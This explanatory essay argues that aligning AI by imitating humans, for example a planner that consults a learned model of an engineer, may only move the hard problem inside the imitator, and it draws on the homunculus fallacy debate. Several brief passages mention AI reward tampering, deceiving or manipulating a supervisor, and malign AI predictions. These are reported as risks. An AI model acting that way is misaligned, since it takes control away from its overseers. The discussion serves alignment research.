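# When aligning AI by imitating humans only relocates the problem

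## What it means to align an AI by imitating humans

A human imitation proposal is a plan for safe artificial intelligence that relies on a system acting, answering or judging as a human would. It aims to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get a capable AI system to pursue what its designers or users want, including in situations its training did not cover. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) framed the problem as how to create agents that behave as the user intends. It focused on the simplest case, one system and one user, and set aside whose intentions should count and how to weigh one person's against another's.

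Even that case is hard, because a machine does what its program specifies. Soares warns in *The Value Learning Problem* that a formal specification could fit human intentions poorly. For example, researchers grade machine translations with an automatic score called BLEU, but Leike and colleagues note that optimising such a score directly yields degenerate output. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a more worrying case in which a human observer rewards a robot for making a sandwich. A capable enough robot could collect more reward by taking the reward button from the observer and pressing it itself.

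Imitation is a way to align an AI without writing down its goal. The designers find a person who already behaves well and train the AI to behave the same way.

### How imitation learning works

Imitation learning starts from a record of what an expert did. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the standard setting, in which the record is a list of situations, each paired with the action the expert took in it. For a driver, the situation might be a camera image and the action a turn of the wheel. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in any situation. The expert also has a policy in this sense, and the aim of training is to approximate it.

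The simplest method is behaviour cloning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents it as ordinary supervised learning, the kind of training that also produces image classifiers. The policy has a large set of adjustable numbers, written θ. Training adjusts them so as to raise the probability of the action that the expert actually took. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the quantity that training minimises. In slightly simpler notation it is

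$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here D is the record, s is a situation, a is the recorded action, π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to that action, and E is the average over the record. If the driver turned right at a crossroads, a policy that gave "right" a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.69. The penalty drops to 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and rises to 4.6 at 0.01. Developers train language models on the same kind of objective, with the text so far as the situation and the next fragment of text as the action.

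The formula contains only recorded situations and recorded actions. It has no term for the driver's goal or for whether turning right was wise. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* states explicitly that behaviour cloning assumes an expert who acts optimally. The record also covers only situations the expert encountered. A policy running on its own can make a small mistake and reach a situation the expert never faced, which is why *Physical AI* cautions that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in use.

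### Why imitation looks safe

The basic argument, as Leike and colleagues gave it in 2018, is that an agent that imitates aligned human behaviour well enough should be aligned too.

The appeal of imitating humans is easiest to see in Taylor et al. (2016), a MIRI research agenda. To them, writing a fully aligned, general-purpose goal by hand looks impossibly difficult. Having the machine learn the goal does not obviously help, since it is hard to see how anyone could become confident that it has learned the intended goal and not a similar one that diverges in some case nobody has found yet. One partial remedy is a system that stops and consults a person whenever its training leaves the right action unclear. Taylor et al. take this idea to its limit by giving the system the goal of doing what a trusted person would have done after some thought. If the system optimises that goal correctly, they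 argue, the outcome is no worse than if the trusted person had held the system's capabilities.

Copying behaviour also avoids the need to infer the goals behind it. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward people are pursuing from what they do, but Leike and colleagues point out that behaviour alone does not determine the reward. For example, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. As MIRI put it in the talk featuring the sandwich-making robot, an imitator can also bring a machine's cognitive advantages to a task while mostly sticking to fairly normal strategies.

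*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) is the boldest recent defence of imitation. It points out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and accepted extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, while an advanced imitator should be a good imitation. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a catastrophe, and the paper answers six attempts to meet it.

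Leike and colleagues were less optimistic about imitation. Demonstrations have to come from experts, who may be expensive. Much of what makes an expert good, such as drawing an analogy from another field, barely shows in their actions. Imitated behaviour may generalise less well to new situations than a learned reward would, and even a perfect imitator is no better than the expert it copies. Leike and colleagues expected other methods to outperform imitation in the long run, though imitators might first be useful as research assistants.

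Those caveats are mostly about cost and performance. They don't undermine the safety argument, which is nearly a tautology, since a close enough copy of something good is good. The difficulty is in what "aligned" and "sufficiently well" mean. Even the target must be stated carefully. Taylor et al. mention a system that performs brain surgery on the trusted person to find out more exactly what that person would have done.

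### Four families of proposal

The simplest family of proposals imitates humans directly. Michael Cohen's *just imitate humans* (2019) sketches a version in which a group of people live in a house with a computer. The experimenters show them images, videos and audio files and record what they type. Each keystroke counts as an action, and everything between keystrokes counts as an observation. Training selects the most probable policy given the record, and the designers then freeze it. Cohen asked whether many such imitators, running much faster than people, could stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Proposals of this kind still appear, such as Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025).

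In the second family, a planner consults a model of a human. The planner may be nothing like a person, but it acts only on plans that the person would approve. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, explains the appeal of this design, drawing on earlier work by Abram Demski and Paul Christiano. A system that tries to obtain a person's future approval has a reason to deceive or manipulate that person. If the system instead scores each plan by the person's present judgement, the plan "brainwash the supervisor" gets a low score and is rejected. Byrnes estimates that a useful system would need billions or trillions of these evaluations, which is too many for a real supervisor, so a learned substitute has to do the scoring.

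A third family arranges many imitated humans in a tree. Someone who wants to know how many pineapples there are in Denmark can ask what the country's population is, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long a pineapple keeps, and then combine the answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a training scheme that follows this pattern. A person answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate the assisted person, and the cycle repeats. In the ideal limit, the result is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a vast tree of humans who pass questions to one another. Hubinger says the tree's safety is likely to depend heavily on which humans are in it and what policy they follow.

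The last family uses a predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a large language model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world, given the text so far. An operator could supply the first page of a careful researcher's project and have the model predict the write-up from a year later. But the operator can specify only what is observable. If a malign AI could have written the same first page, the model may predict what that AI would write next instead of what the researcher would. Hubinger and colleagues therefore focus mostly on making sure the model predicts a human.

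All four families use a learned human model, meaning a trained component that predicts or reproduces a person's behaviour, at the point where the system needs good judgement.

### A planner that consults a model of Ada

Suppose a city's water company uses an AI planner to cut the electricity its pumps use. Ada, a careful engineer at the company, has approved or refused thousands of plans over her career. The developers train a model on that record, with the plans as situations and Ada's verdicts as actions. Before acting, the planner gives the model each candidate plan and asks, "Would you approve this plan?" It carries out a plan only if the model assigns a high probability to "yes".

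This sounds reassuring. Ada would never approve a plan that saved power by letting a hospital run dry, so the planner will not carry one out. The case is invented, but it is close to the arrangement that Byrnes describes, and the reassurance takes a good deal for granted:

1. The model is accurate. On ordinary plans, its answers match the ones Ada would give.
2. It stays accurate on strange plans. The planner searches far more widely than the company's engineers ever did, so it will turn up plans unlike any in Ada's record.
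3. Nothing else inside the model is steering. The answers come from a prediction of Ada, and no other process in the network pushes them towards an end of its own.
4. Ada can judge the plan. Being cleverer than the planner would not be enough for this, since some faults are easier to commit than to detect. Taylor et al. give the example of a program that plagiarises a novel and disguises the copying.
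5. Ada's judgement is good. What she would approve, having understood it, is what the company and the city should want.

Any of these can fail while the other four hold. For example, a perfect copy of Ada would still approve a harmful plan that she did not understand. Even if Ada were wise and understood every plan, that would not protect against harm if the model of her is inaccurate on plans that reroute water in ways no engineer has tried.

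The proposal may seem to solve the problem only because it uses the name "Ada". The system contains a network fitted to Ada's past verdicts, but the sentence "the planner does only what Ada would approve" brings to mind a sensible woman with decades of experience. The listener then credits the system with her understanding of what people want and her ability to notice side effects. Philosophers of mind have long objected to a similar move, in which a theory explains how a person sees or thinks by placing a little man inside the head who does the seeing or thinking.

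Alignment researchers have also made complaints of this kind. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Nate Soares (2022) reviewed more than a dozen research directions and concluded that most of them either assumed away the central difficulty or worked on something else. The difficulty he had in mind was that a system's abilities may extend to new situations when its alignment does not. One proposal he criticized, associated with the researcher Eric Drexler, was to divide AI into separate narrow services so that no single system is dangerous. Soares replied that either the services would be too weak to matter or one of them would be generally intelligent enough to pose the entire alignment problem by itself. He warned that the essay's short dialogues might misrepresent the people in them, and the essay was not about imitated humans. But his objection to the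 services fits the Ada model well, since the system as a whole looks safe only because one component contains all the difficult parts of the problem.

### Relocation and useful reduction

A good deal of engineering consists of moving problems to places where someone can solve them. Moving a problem is a useful reduction if it makes the problem easier to solve or check, and a relocation if it merely puts an unsolved requirement inside a component where it is no easier to meet or check.

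Reward modelling, the main proposal of Leike and colleagues, is a fair example of a useful reduction. A user gives feedback on outcomes, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and a separate agent trains to earn the predicted reward. This moves the problem to getting the user's intentions into the reward model, which is easier in many cases because judging an outcome tends to take less skill than producing it. People who cannot do a backflip can still tell whether a robot has done one. Developers can also test the reward model separately from the agent. Leike and colleagues reproduce results from nine Atari games, in which researchers compared the learned reward with the game's own score. The two agreed well in Beamrider, Hero and Q*bert and poorly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. The comparison could expose these failures because the game score does not depend on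 the reward model being right.

The same paper gives examples of relocation, though it does not use the word. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a user and a machine play a game in which only the user knows the true reward function. The machine starts with a prior, which assigns an initial probability to each possible reward function. Leike and colleagues object that this replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions. They see a similar limit to mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification. If the specification is a learned model, the proof is only as reliable as that model.

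It is not obvious which of these the Ada model resembles. Some of the assumptions behind it look easier to check than a hand-written goal would be. Ada's colleagues have watched her work for years and can say something about her judgement. The developers can hold back a few hundred of her past verdicts and see how many the model predicts. The model's verdicts are harder to check when a plan resembles nothing in the record. Leike and colleagues concede that evaluating an output may be no easier than producing it when the output is only a yes or no, which is all the Ada model produces. To find out whether its "yes" to an unfamiliar plan is correct, somebody has to judge the plan themselves or ask Ada, who can review only a handful of the millions of plans the planner may consider.

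## The little man in the head and how explanations get rid of him

Philosophers call the little man a homunculus, from the Latin for "little person". In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Carrie Figdor traces the word to an old theory of reproduction in which the embryo already contained a complete human being in miniature. The theory explained the embryo's human form by assuming a miniature person who already had that form, which needed explaining just as much. Seventeenth-century supporters of mechanical explanation rejected the theory as idle.

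Theories of the mind can go wrong in the same way, and vision is the standard example. Light from a tree enters the eye and forms an image on the retina, the layer of light-sensitive cells at the back. The optic nerve carries a signal to the visual cortex, which passes it on to the rest of the brain, where something "sees" the tree. Abram Demski's *Homunculus Fallacy*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, grants that visual information does travel inwards like this. But whatever "sees" the tree has to take in an image and make out a tree, which is what the whole person was doing. If the theory is right about how seeing works, this inner viewer needs an eye, a nerve and a cortex of its own, and a second viewer to look at what arrives there. The second viewer needs a third, and so on, so the theory never explains how a pattern of light becomes the sight of a tree.

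Serious scientists have made this mistake without mentioning a little man. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler wondered why the world looks upright when the image on the retina is upside down, and at first suspected that a second lens inside the eye turned the image back. Geert Keil argues in *Homunkulismus in den Kognitionswissenschaften* that the puzzle arises only if somebody is looking at the retina, and nobody is. According to *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014), Descartes warned readers against imagining eyes in the brain but also suggested that the soul could look at the pictures there.

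### Ryle's regress

The same regress can arise without any pictures. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked what he called "the intellectualist legend", the view that to act intelligently is to consider a suitable rule and then carry it out. On this view a chef has to recite the recipe inwardly before cooking from it, and a chess player has to run through the relevant rules and tactics before each move. Ryle's main objection goes like this:

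1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if an earlier inner act of considering a suitable rule guided it.
2. Considering a rule is also something a person can do intelligently or stupidly. A man about to rescue a swimmer could call to mind a cooking recipe.
3. If the person considers the rule stupidly, that cannot make the resulting act intelligent. The considering has to be intelligent too.
4. By step 1, a still earlier inner act must then have guided the considering.
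5. The same reasoning applies to that earlier act, and to the one before it, without end.
6. So nobody could act intelligently without first completing an endless series of inner acts, which is impossible.
7. People do act intelligently. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false.

Applying a rule starts a regress, just as choosing one does. A rule is always somewhat general and cannot cover every detail of a case, so a person needs good sense to apply it well, and a further rule about how to apply it would have the same problem. Ryle observed that a soldier does not become a shrewd general by agreeing with Clausewitz's principles of strategy.

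Ryle argued that intelligence cannot always come from an earlier act of planning, without denying that people plan or that planning helps. A witty person, for example, makes good jokes and spots bad ones without being able to state any rules for joking. Ryle concluded that the difference between sensible and silly acts is "not their parentage but their procedure".

Step 3 mattered most to later philosophers. It assumes that only something intelligent can make an act intelligent. Anyone who can show how unintelligent processes add up to an intelligent act can reject that assumption, and the series can then stop.

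### Kenny's name for the mistake

Anthony Kenny named the mistake the homunculus fallacy in 1971. In a passage that Keil quotes, he defined it as the "reckless application of human-being predicates to insufficiently human-like objects". These predicates are words such as "sees", "decides" and "interprets", which ordinarily describe people. Kenny considered postulating an actual little man only the most naive form of the mistake.

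Kenny admitted that misusing a word is not strictly a fallacy, because a fallacy is a bad inference. The bad inference is that, since a person sees, the person's brain sees. Keil finds it implausible that anyone reasons this way in general. Nobody infers that, since a car can roll, its petrol tank can too. Keil therefore recommends the narrower objection that a theorist who promises to explain an ability must do more than point to a part of the system that has the same ability. This objection leaves open whether words like "sees" can ever apply to a part of a person or to a machine.

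Keil's version is the useful one for judging imitation proposals because we can apply it without deciding whether a neural network can literally approve of a plan.

### Endless series and empty explanations

Critics of the little man object that the series of little men never ends, and that even the first one explains nothing. These objections are easy to confuse, but they are separate, since an endless series can be harmless and an explanation can be empty without starting a series. Balderas Rosas treats the second objection as a result of the first, arguing that bringing in the little man gains nothing because his abilities need explaining too.

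If it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, true that it is true that it is raining, and so on forever. This regress is harmless because the rain makes the first statement true and all the others follow from it. In Ryle's series, however, each act requires another act before it, so nothing ever begins. Philosophers call such a regress vicious. Anyone who uses a regress as an objection has to show both that the series exists and that it is vicious.

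Whether a regress is vicious can depend on the question. Suppose every chicken hatched from an egg and every egg came from an earlier chicken, back through an infinite past. This series explains where any particular chicken came from, but not why there are chickens at all. The inner viewer fails in the second way, because the question was how anything manages to see.

The best-known empty explanation comes from a comedy by Molière, in which a physician says a sleeping potion works because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to bring on sleep. This explanation doesn't lead to a regress, but it only restates the effect in grander words. Demski compares the homunculus with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought explained fire. In both cases, somebody makes a real attempt to break a phenomenon down but ends up only naming what they couldn't explain.

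The explanation would still be empty even if the series of inner viewers stopped. A theorist could declare that the third little man simply sees, with no fourth man inside him, but sight would be as puzzling as before.

For this reason, "regress" is often the wrong objection to an imitation proposal. In the water company's system, the planner consults a model of the engineer Ada, and that model does not consult another. A critic should instead ask whether consulting the model of Ada explains anything.

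### Repaying a loan of intelligence

Jerry Fodor's 1968 example of a little man shows how an explanation can start out empty and improve. In it, a person can tie their shoes because a little man in their head follows a rulebook for tying shoes. Figdor reads the story as ridicule in the spirit of Molière, and it is ridiculous as a finished theory, but the rulebook is a start. Suppose one rule is to cross the left lace over the right. Following that rule takes less skill than tying a shoe, and a scientist could break it down further into finger movements, and then into signals to particular muscles. Once no instruction needs a reader who understands it, the theory no longer needs the little man. Fodor called the little man a "representative pro tem", a temporary stand-in for a full set of instructions that mentions no unanalysed mental process.

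Daniel Dennett turned this into a general method. In 1969 he dismissed the little man in the brain as a device that serves "only to postpone analysis", and Keil finds it remarkable that he later became one of the strongest defenders of homunculi. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Dennett came to defend postponing the analysis only if the theorist later completes it. A theorist who describes one part of the brain as sending a message to another has assumed that the second part can read. Dennett called this taking out a loan of intelligence. The theorist repays it by replacing the reader with a team of simpler parts, then replacing each of those with still simpler ones, and has discharged the homunculi once a plain mechanism could do every remaining job.

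Balderas Rosas points out, in describing Dennett's method, that programmers work this way all the time. They start with what the whole system should do and divide that task into simpler ones, until each is something they know how to build.

Imagine a machine that puts a shelf of books in alphabetical order. Explaining this by saying "it contains a sorter" would appeal to a dormitive virtue. A better explanation is that the machine compares the first two books and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. It then moves one place along and does the same. At the end of the shelf it goes back to the beginning, and it stops after a pass in which it made no swaps. One part compares two titles, another swaps two books and a third keeps track of whether a swap has happened, but no part can sort a shelf by itself.

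We still have to explain a little intelligence in the part that compares titles, since it seems to know the alphabet. The designer can remove the need for this knowledge by giving each letter a number from 1 to 26 and having the part compare the titles letter by letter until two numbers differ. A simple circuit can detect which of two numbers is larger, so the machine can put the shelf in order without any part that understands the alphabet.

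Robert Cummins called explanations like this one functional analysis, and gave a general account of them in 1975 and again in 1983. For example, an assembly line can produce a car, although no single station can, because of what each station does and the order in which they do it. Cummins held that a functional analysis explains more when the parts' abilities are less sophisticated than the ability of the whole, when they are different in kind from it, and when the way the parts fit together accounts for more of the result. The explanation of the book-sorting machine does well on all three measures. Explaining a machine as a sorter plus an on-off switch would do badly on them, even though that explanation also divides the machine into parts.

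In a passage that Figdor quotes, William Lycan says that homunculi are useful provided that they do not "simply parrot the intelligent capacities being explained". A good theory replaces the single little man with a team whose members are "more specialized and less talented".

Figdor, who argues that such restrictions are unnecessary, reconstructs them as three conditions on an explanation of a mental ability:

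1. The abilities of the parts differ from the ability of the whole.
2. The abilities of the parts are simpler than the ability of the whole.
3. The theorist repeats the process at each level until the remaining parts have no intelligence at all.

An account can meet the first condition and still fail the second. In a 1982 book, David Marr explained vision as a series of stages that turn the pattern of light on the retina into a sketch of its geometry, and finally into a description of the objects in front of the viewer. Keil complains that Marr never says who receives these descriptions, and so replaces the inner viewer with an inner reader. Reading is a different ability from seeing, but hardly a simpler one. The complaint is a little harsh, because breaking vision into stages that a computer could carry out is real progress. It is strongest at the end of the process, where something still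 has to use the finished description.

### What the conditions mean for the model of Ada

Dennett, Cummins and Lycan were trying to explain minds. An engineer has a different aim, so applying their standard to a safety proposal needs further argument. The water company can employ Ada without a theory of how she thinks. If the planner sent every plan to her in person, the company would not be borrowing any intelligence.

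The loan begins when the company replaces Ada with a trained network. The network must tell acceptable plans from unacceptable ones, including plans unlike any Ada ever saw, which is the same ability the designers wanted the whole system to have. They have not broken that ability into simpler ones, and training only fits the network to judgments Ada has already made. So "the planner is safe because it contains a model of Ada" fails all three conditions and explains no more than the dormitive virtue does.

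Such an explanation may still be true. Molière's potion presumably did send people to sleep, and a doctor could have established that by giving it to patients and watching. But the doctor could not have predicted from its "dormitive virtue" what it would do at ten times the dose, or in a patient who had been drinking, without knowing how it works or running more trials. Similarly, the company cannot predict from the label "model of Ada" how the network will judge an unfamiliar plan.

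### The central executive

Psychologists spent decades trying to get rid of one homunculus. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed a theory of working memory, the system that keeps a few items in mind while a person uses them. They had found that healthy adults could hold three words or digits in order during a demanding reasoning or comprehension task without doing worse at either, but that holding six made the other task harder. They took this to mean that people have a small short-term store that can run alongside reasoning, and need some further control process once it is full.

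In the theory that grew out of this work, one store held speech sounds, another visual and spatial information, and a "central executive" did everything else, such as directing attention and making decisions. The theory was useful even though it left so much unexplained. Hitch (2024) recalls in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* that it offered a new way to understand a patient with a severe short-term memory problem, whose speech store could be damaged while the executive was intact.

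But the executive was plainly a little man. Logie (2016), in *Retiring the Central Executive*, asks what controls the controller, and what controls that. Baddeley had conceded much of this in 1996, calling the executive a "conceptual ragbag" for abilities that nobody yet understood. He planned to keep it as a placeholder and split off its functions one at a time, until psychologists no longer needed it.

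One of those functions was doing two things at once. In a 1986 experiment that Logie describes, Baddeley and colleagues asked people to repeat strings of digits while following a moving target with a stylus. The researchers found the longest string and the fastest target each person could manage separately, then combined the two tasks at those levels. Healthy adults, young and old, kept about 80 to 85 per cent of their single-task performance, which should have collapsed if both tasks drew on a single pool of attention. People with Alzheimer's disease lost around 40 per cent.

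This suggests that coordinating two tasks is a separate ability, which Alzheimer's disease can damage but normal ageing does not. A later study made the tracking task harder but kept the digit task the same. Tracking got worse, but digit recall did not, even in the Alzheimer's group, which counts against the idea that those patients were simply overwhelmed by difficulty. The experiments are good evidence that the executive has parts, but they do not show how any part works.

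### From one manager to several

Many psychologists followed the same plan of dividing the executive into simpler parts. Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014), in *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, recall the slogan for this plan, "Let a hundred idiots flourish!", but argue that the parts were not simple enough. Researchers had replaced the executive with functions called "shifting", "updating" and "inhibition", and then used those names as explanations. Saying that a person stopped an action through inhibition only restates that the person stopped.

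The stop-signal task shows how a label like "inhibition" can hide several processes. Participants respond to a stimulus as fast as they can, but have to hold back if a second signal appears. Many researchers, including Verbruggen and colleagues in some of their earlier work, took the estimated stopping time as a measure of how long inhibition takes. But that time also includes noticing the signal and selecting the stop response, so someone who is slow to stop may have good "inhibition" and just be slow to notice the signal.

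Verbruggen and colleagues propose a mechanism with simpler parts. Once a person has noticed a carrot and a bag of crisps, evidence for each possible action builds up in its own counter, and the first counter to reach a threshold decides what the person does. Suppose the threshold is 20 units, and evidence arrives at 50 units a second for eating the carrot and 40 units a second for eating the crisps. The carrot's counter reaches the threshold in 0.4 seconds and the crisps' counter would take 0.5 seconds, so the person eats the carrot. Counting up to a threshold takes no intelligence. But the counters don't explain why evidence for the carrot arrives faster, and Verbruggen and colleagues look for the explanation in preparation, stored task rules and learning.

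### A gate without a gatekeeper

Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, in *Banishing the Homunculus* (2006), went further with one of the executive's jobs, deciding what to keep in mind. They illustrate their computer model with a task in which digits and letters appear one at a time. The target is an A followed immediately by an X if the most recent digit was a 1, and a B followed by a Y if it was a 2. Participants press one key for a target and another for everything else, and have to ignore irrelevant symbols such as C.

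This task seems to need a manager to remember the digit through a long run of letters, replace the stored letter when the next relevant one appears, and keep out distractions. Memory has to be easy to change at some moments and hard to change at others. In Hazy and colleagues' model, gates meet both demands. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, stores items in many small groups of neurons. The basal ganglia, a set of structures deeper in the brain, control a separate gate for each group. "Go" neurons open a gate to let a new item in, and "NoGo" neurons keep it shut.

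If the sequence is 1, C, A, X, the model works as follows:

1. The 1 appears. Go neurons open one gate, and the model stores the 1.
2. The C appears. No gate opens, so the 1 stays where it is.
3. The A appears. A different gate opens, and the model stores the A alongside the 1.
4. The X appears. Together with the stored 1 and A, it triggers the right-hand key.

So far the little man has only moved, because something has to know which gates to open and when. Hazy and colleagues write that their model would need an intelligent homunculus to work the gates unless it could learn the timing or the designer built the knowledge in.

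Their answer is a learning rule based on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. When things go well, a burst of dopamine strengthens the connections that made the Go neurons fire. When things go badly, a dip strengthens the NoGo side. Storing the 1 is rewarded only later, when an A and an X turn up. But dopamine neurons gradually come to fire at the first sign of a coming reward, so the burst arrives in time to strengthen the decision to store the 1. With this rule the model learned the task by trial and error, starting with no knowledge of when to open the gates.

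The learning rule also predicted how Parkinson's disease would affect learning. The disease lowers dopamine, so patients off their medication should be worse at learning from good outcomes but still able to learn from bad ones. Medication should reverse the pattern. Hazy and colleagues report that patients in a choice task behaved as predicted. Drugs that alter dopamine release had matching effects in healthy young adults, including on a version of the letter task. These results are stronger support than computer models usually have, which is that they solve the problem they were built for. Psychologists still work with the idea, and *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* (2025) describes the model as influential.

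The theory meets all three conditions, so it does discharge the little man. Gates open or stay shut and connections get stronger or weaker, and neither process involves deciding what matters, even in a simpler form. The theory explains, without a manager, how a system comes to keep a 1 in mind and ignore a C.

### What the model left unexplained

The explanation accounts for only part of what the executive did. An adult can perform the letter task after hearing the instructions and trying it a few times, but a monkey may need months of training to learn one new task. Hazy and colleagues admit that neural network models had been closer to the monkey, or worse. They describe the source of the "smarts" that control the system as perhaps the greatest mystery in the field. They guess that people build up a stock of basic mental operations during childhood and then combine these to handle new tasks.

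The researchers had some early evidence for this. They trained a related model on only a fraction of the possible stimuli for each task, for example 30 per cent, then tested it on stimuli it had encountered only in other tasks. It generalised well only when it had both a working prefrontal cortex and a gate. *Cognitive Control*, a later blog article on working memory gating, also reports that such models can reuse what they learned in one setting on a new task, but adds that most models of mental control deal with simple laboratory tasks and do not explain how the system copes with everyday life.

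The modellers also did some of the intelligent work themselves. For a larger version meant to perform many different tasks, they supplied neatly coded shapes and colours, so the model did not have to recognise objects. They specified which task it was doing and gave it an input that could signal directly whether to store, ignore or recall an item. In the smaller model, the gates had learned to make that decision.

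The reward also comes from outside. The experimenters decide that pressing the right-hand key after 1, A, X is correct, and the gates come to open in whatever way earns the reward. The same learning rule would train the gates just as readily if the experimenters rewarded the left-hand key instead.

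## When a part may share the ability of the whole

The gating model meets all three conditions: its parts differ from the whole, do simpler jobs and in the end need no intelligence. Several philosophers deny that a good explanation of a mental ability has to meet these conditions. If they are right, an imitation proposal is not flawed merely because it puts a good judge inside a system that is supposed to judge well.

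### Planets and nuclei

Figdor argues that the homuncular fallacy is not a fallacy. Scientists outside psychology often explain what a thing does by parts that do the same thing, and nobody objects. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate. A machine lifts boxes because its engine has a camshaft that lifts valve covers. In 1982 the philosopher Elliott Sober gave an example with shakier physics, that planets rotate partly because the nuclei of their atoms rotate. A planet turns mainly because the material it formed from was already turning.

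According to Sober, people had misdiagnosed what is wrong with the inner viewer. *Reductionism ad absurdum* (Nizami, 2017) quotes his remark that smart homunculi "may explain why I now see the page in front of me" but not what seeing is. Like the endless line of chickens and eggs, a little viewer could explain a particular case but not the general one. Similarly, the rotation of nuclei could help to explain one planet's rotation without explaining what rotation is.

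A defender of the three conditions could answer that minds are a special case. We already understand rotation, so it does no harm to attribute it to both the whole and a part, but attributing a mental ability to a part of the mind leaves us with an ability we still don't understand. Figdor replies that this concedes the point. If the trouble is that we don't understand the ability, the remedy is to understand it better, whether or not a part has it too.

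Figdor gives two reasons why rotation is not mysterious at any scale. People already knew it from spinning tops, ballerinas and drills. They also have an objective standard, the equations of angular momentum, for telling whether something too small or too distant to watch is rotating. A whole and its parts can share an ability without causing a problem if the ability meets both conditions.

### How to tell whether a fly makes a decision

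Mental abilities easily meet the first condition, because everyone has some idea from their own experience of what deciding or remembering is. For the second, Figdor points to mathematical models of behaviour. The main example is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 for quick choices between two options. In a typical experiment, a student looks at a blurry image and presses one key for a house and another for a face.

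The model resembles the race between the carrot and the crisps, except that it has one running total instead of two counters. The total starts at zero. At each moment it moves a little towards the correct answer, on average, and random noise pushes it one way or the other:

$$dX = v\,dt + s\,dW$$

X is the total so far, v is the average rate at which evidence for the correct answer builds up, and s dW is the noise, with s setting its size. A clearer image means a larger v. The student answers when the total reaches a threshold, at +a for the correct answer or −a for the wrong one. The chance of being correct and the average time to decide follow from these numbers:

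$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av/s^2}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{av}{s^2}\right)$$

Suppose v and s are both 1 and time is measured in seconds. With the thresholds at 0.5, the student is right about 73 per cent of the time and takes 0.23 seconds on average. Raising the thresholds to 1 increases accuracy to 88 per cent and the average time to 0.76 seconds. People show the same trade-off when an experimenter tells them to hurry or to be careful.

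Researchers later used the model in a 2014 study of how a gene called FoxP affects the speed and accuracy of fruit flies' decisions. The flies' choices might not have fit equations developed for people. Figdor thinks this possibility makes the standard objective, because the answer does not depend on whether a fly seems like the kind of creature that decides things. The same test could apply to a part of an animal, such as a group of neurons.

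Figdor grants that "decision" may not mean quite the same for a fly as for a student. A good fit shows only that the behaviour has the right pattern. That is a reasonable standard for pressing one of two keys, but nobody has an equation of this kind for good judgement about a city's water supply. Figdor also notes that nothing intrinsic to an artificial neural network determines whether what it represents is a psychological process. Somebody has to establish that from the network's inputs and outputs.

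So the complaint about the model of the engineer Ada needs revising. The developers can reasonably intend the model to have the same ability as the whole system, namely good judgement. The problem is that, although everyone is familiar with good judgement, the developers' only standard for recognising it in a network is Ada's past verdicts and whatever new ones she has time to give.

### Whether the smallest parts are mindless

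Figdor mainly criticises the demand that parts have different and simpler abilities. Joseph Margolis had earlier questioned the need for "stupider" parts. Freud, for instance, explained behaviour by a highly complex unconscious mind, sometimes more complex than the behaviour itself. Many psychologists rejected Freud's theory, but not because it made the unconscious too intelligent.

Margolis (1980), in *The Trouble with Homunculus Theories*, also doubted that Dennett could ever reach parts with no intelligence. In a passage Nizami quotes, Margolis says that neither he nor Dennett knows a way "to reduce the intentional to the non-intentional", that is, to explain states that have a purpose or meaning in terms of states that have neither. Nizami adds that even a homunculus who only answers yes or no is making a decision, which is something whole people do.

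The book-sorting machine counts against Nizami's argument, because the part that "decides" which number is larger is a circuit, and an engineer could describe everything it does in terms of voltages. The argument also relies on defining a homunculus as having the full ability of its host, but Dennett's homunculi don't have it. Margolis's worry is harder to dismiss for abilities such as believing or wanting, because nobody has yet completed the analysis for those.

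Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* makes the charge more precise. Suppose a computer multiplies six by eight by adding six to itself seven times, and does the adding by converting the numbers to binary and following simple rules for ones and zeros. Dennett would say that a crowd of stupid homunculi who can only write a one or a zero has replaced the clever one who could multiply. Searle replies that four volts in the circuit counts as a one, and seven as a zero, only because somebody decided to read them that way. The decomposition therefore still relies on a reader, who is now outside it.

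Searle claims that on the textbook definition of computation even a wall is running a word processor, since some pattern among its molecules has the right structure. He concedes that a stricter definition would probably rule out the wall, but thinks that computation would still depend on an observer. This is a problem for the theory that the brain is a computer, because a brain has no user. Searle sees no such problem for commercial computers, because "each user is the homunculus in question" and so acts as the observer.

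The water company's planner is a computer with users, so Searle's argument does not count against it. The argument does bear on what the planner's answers mean. The network produces a number, which the developers read as "Ada would approve". That reading is justified only to the extent that the number rises and falls with what Ada would actually approve.

### Words that belong to whole people

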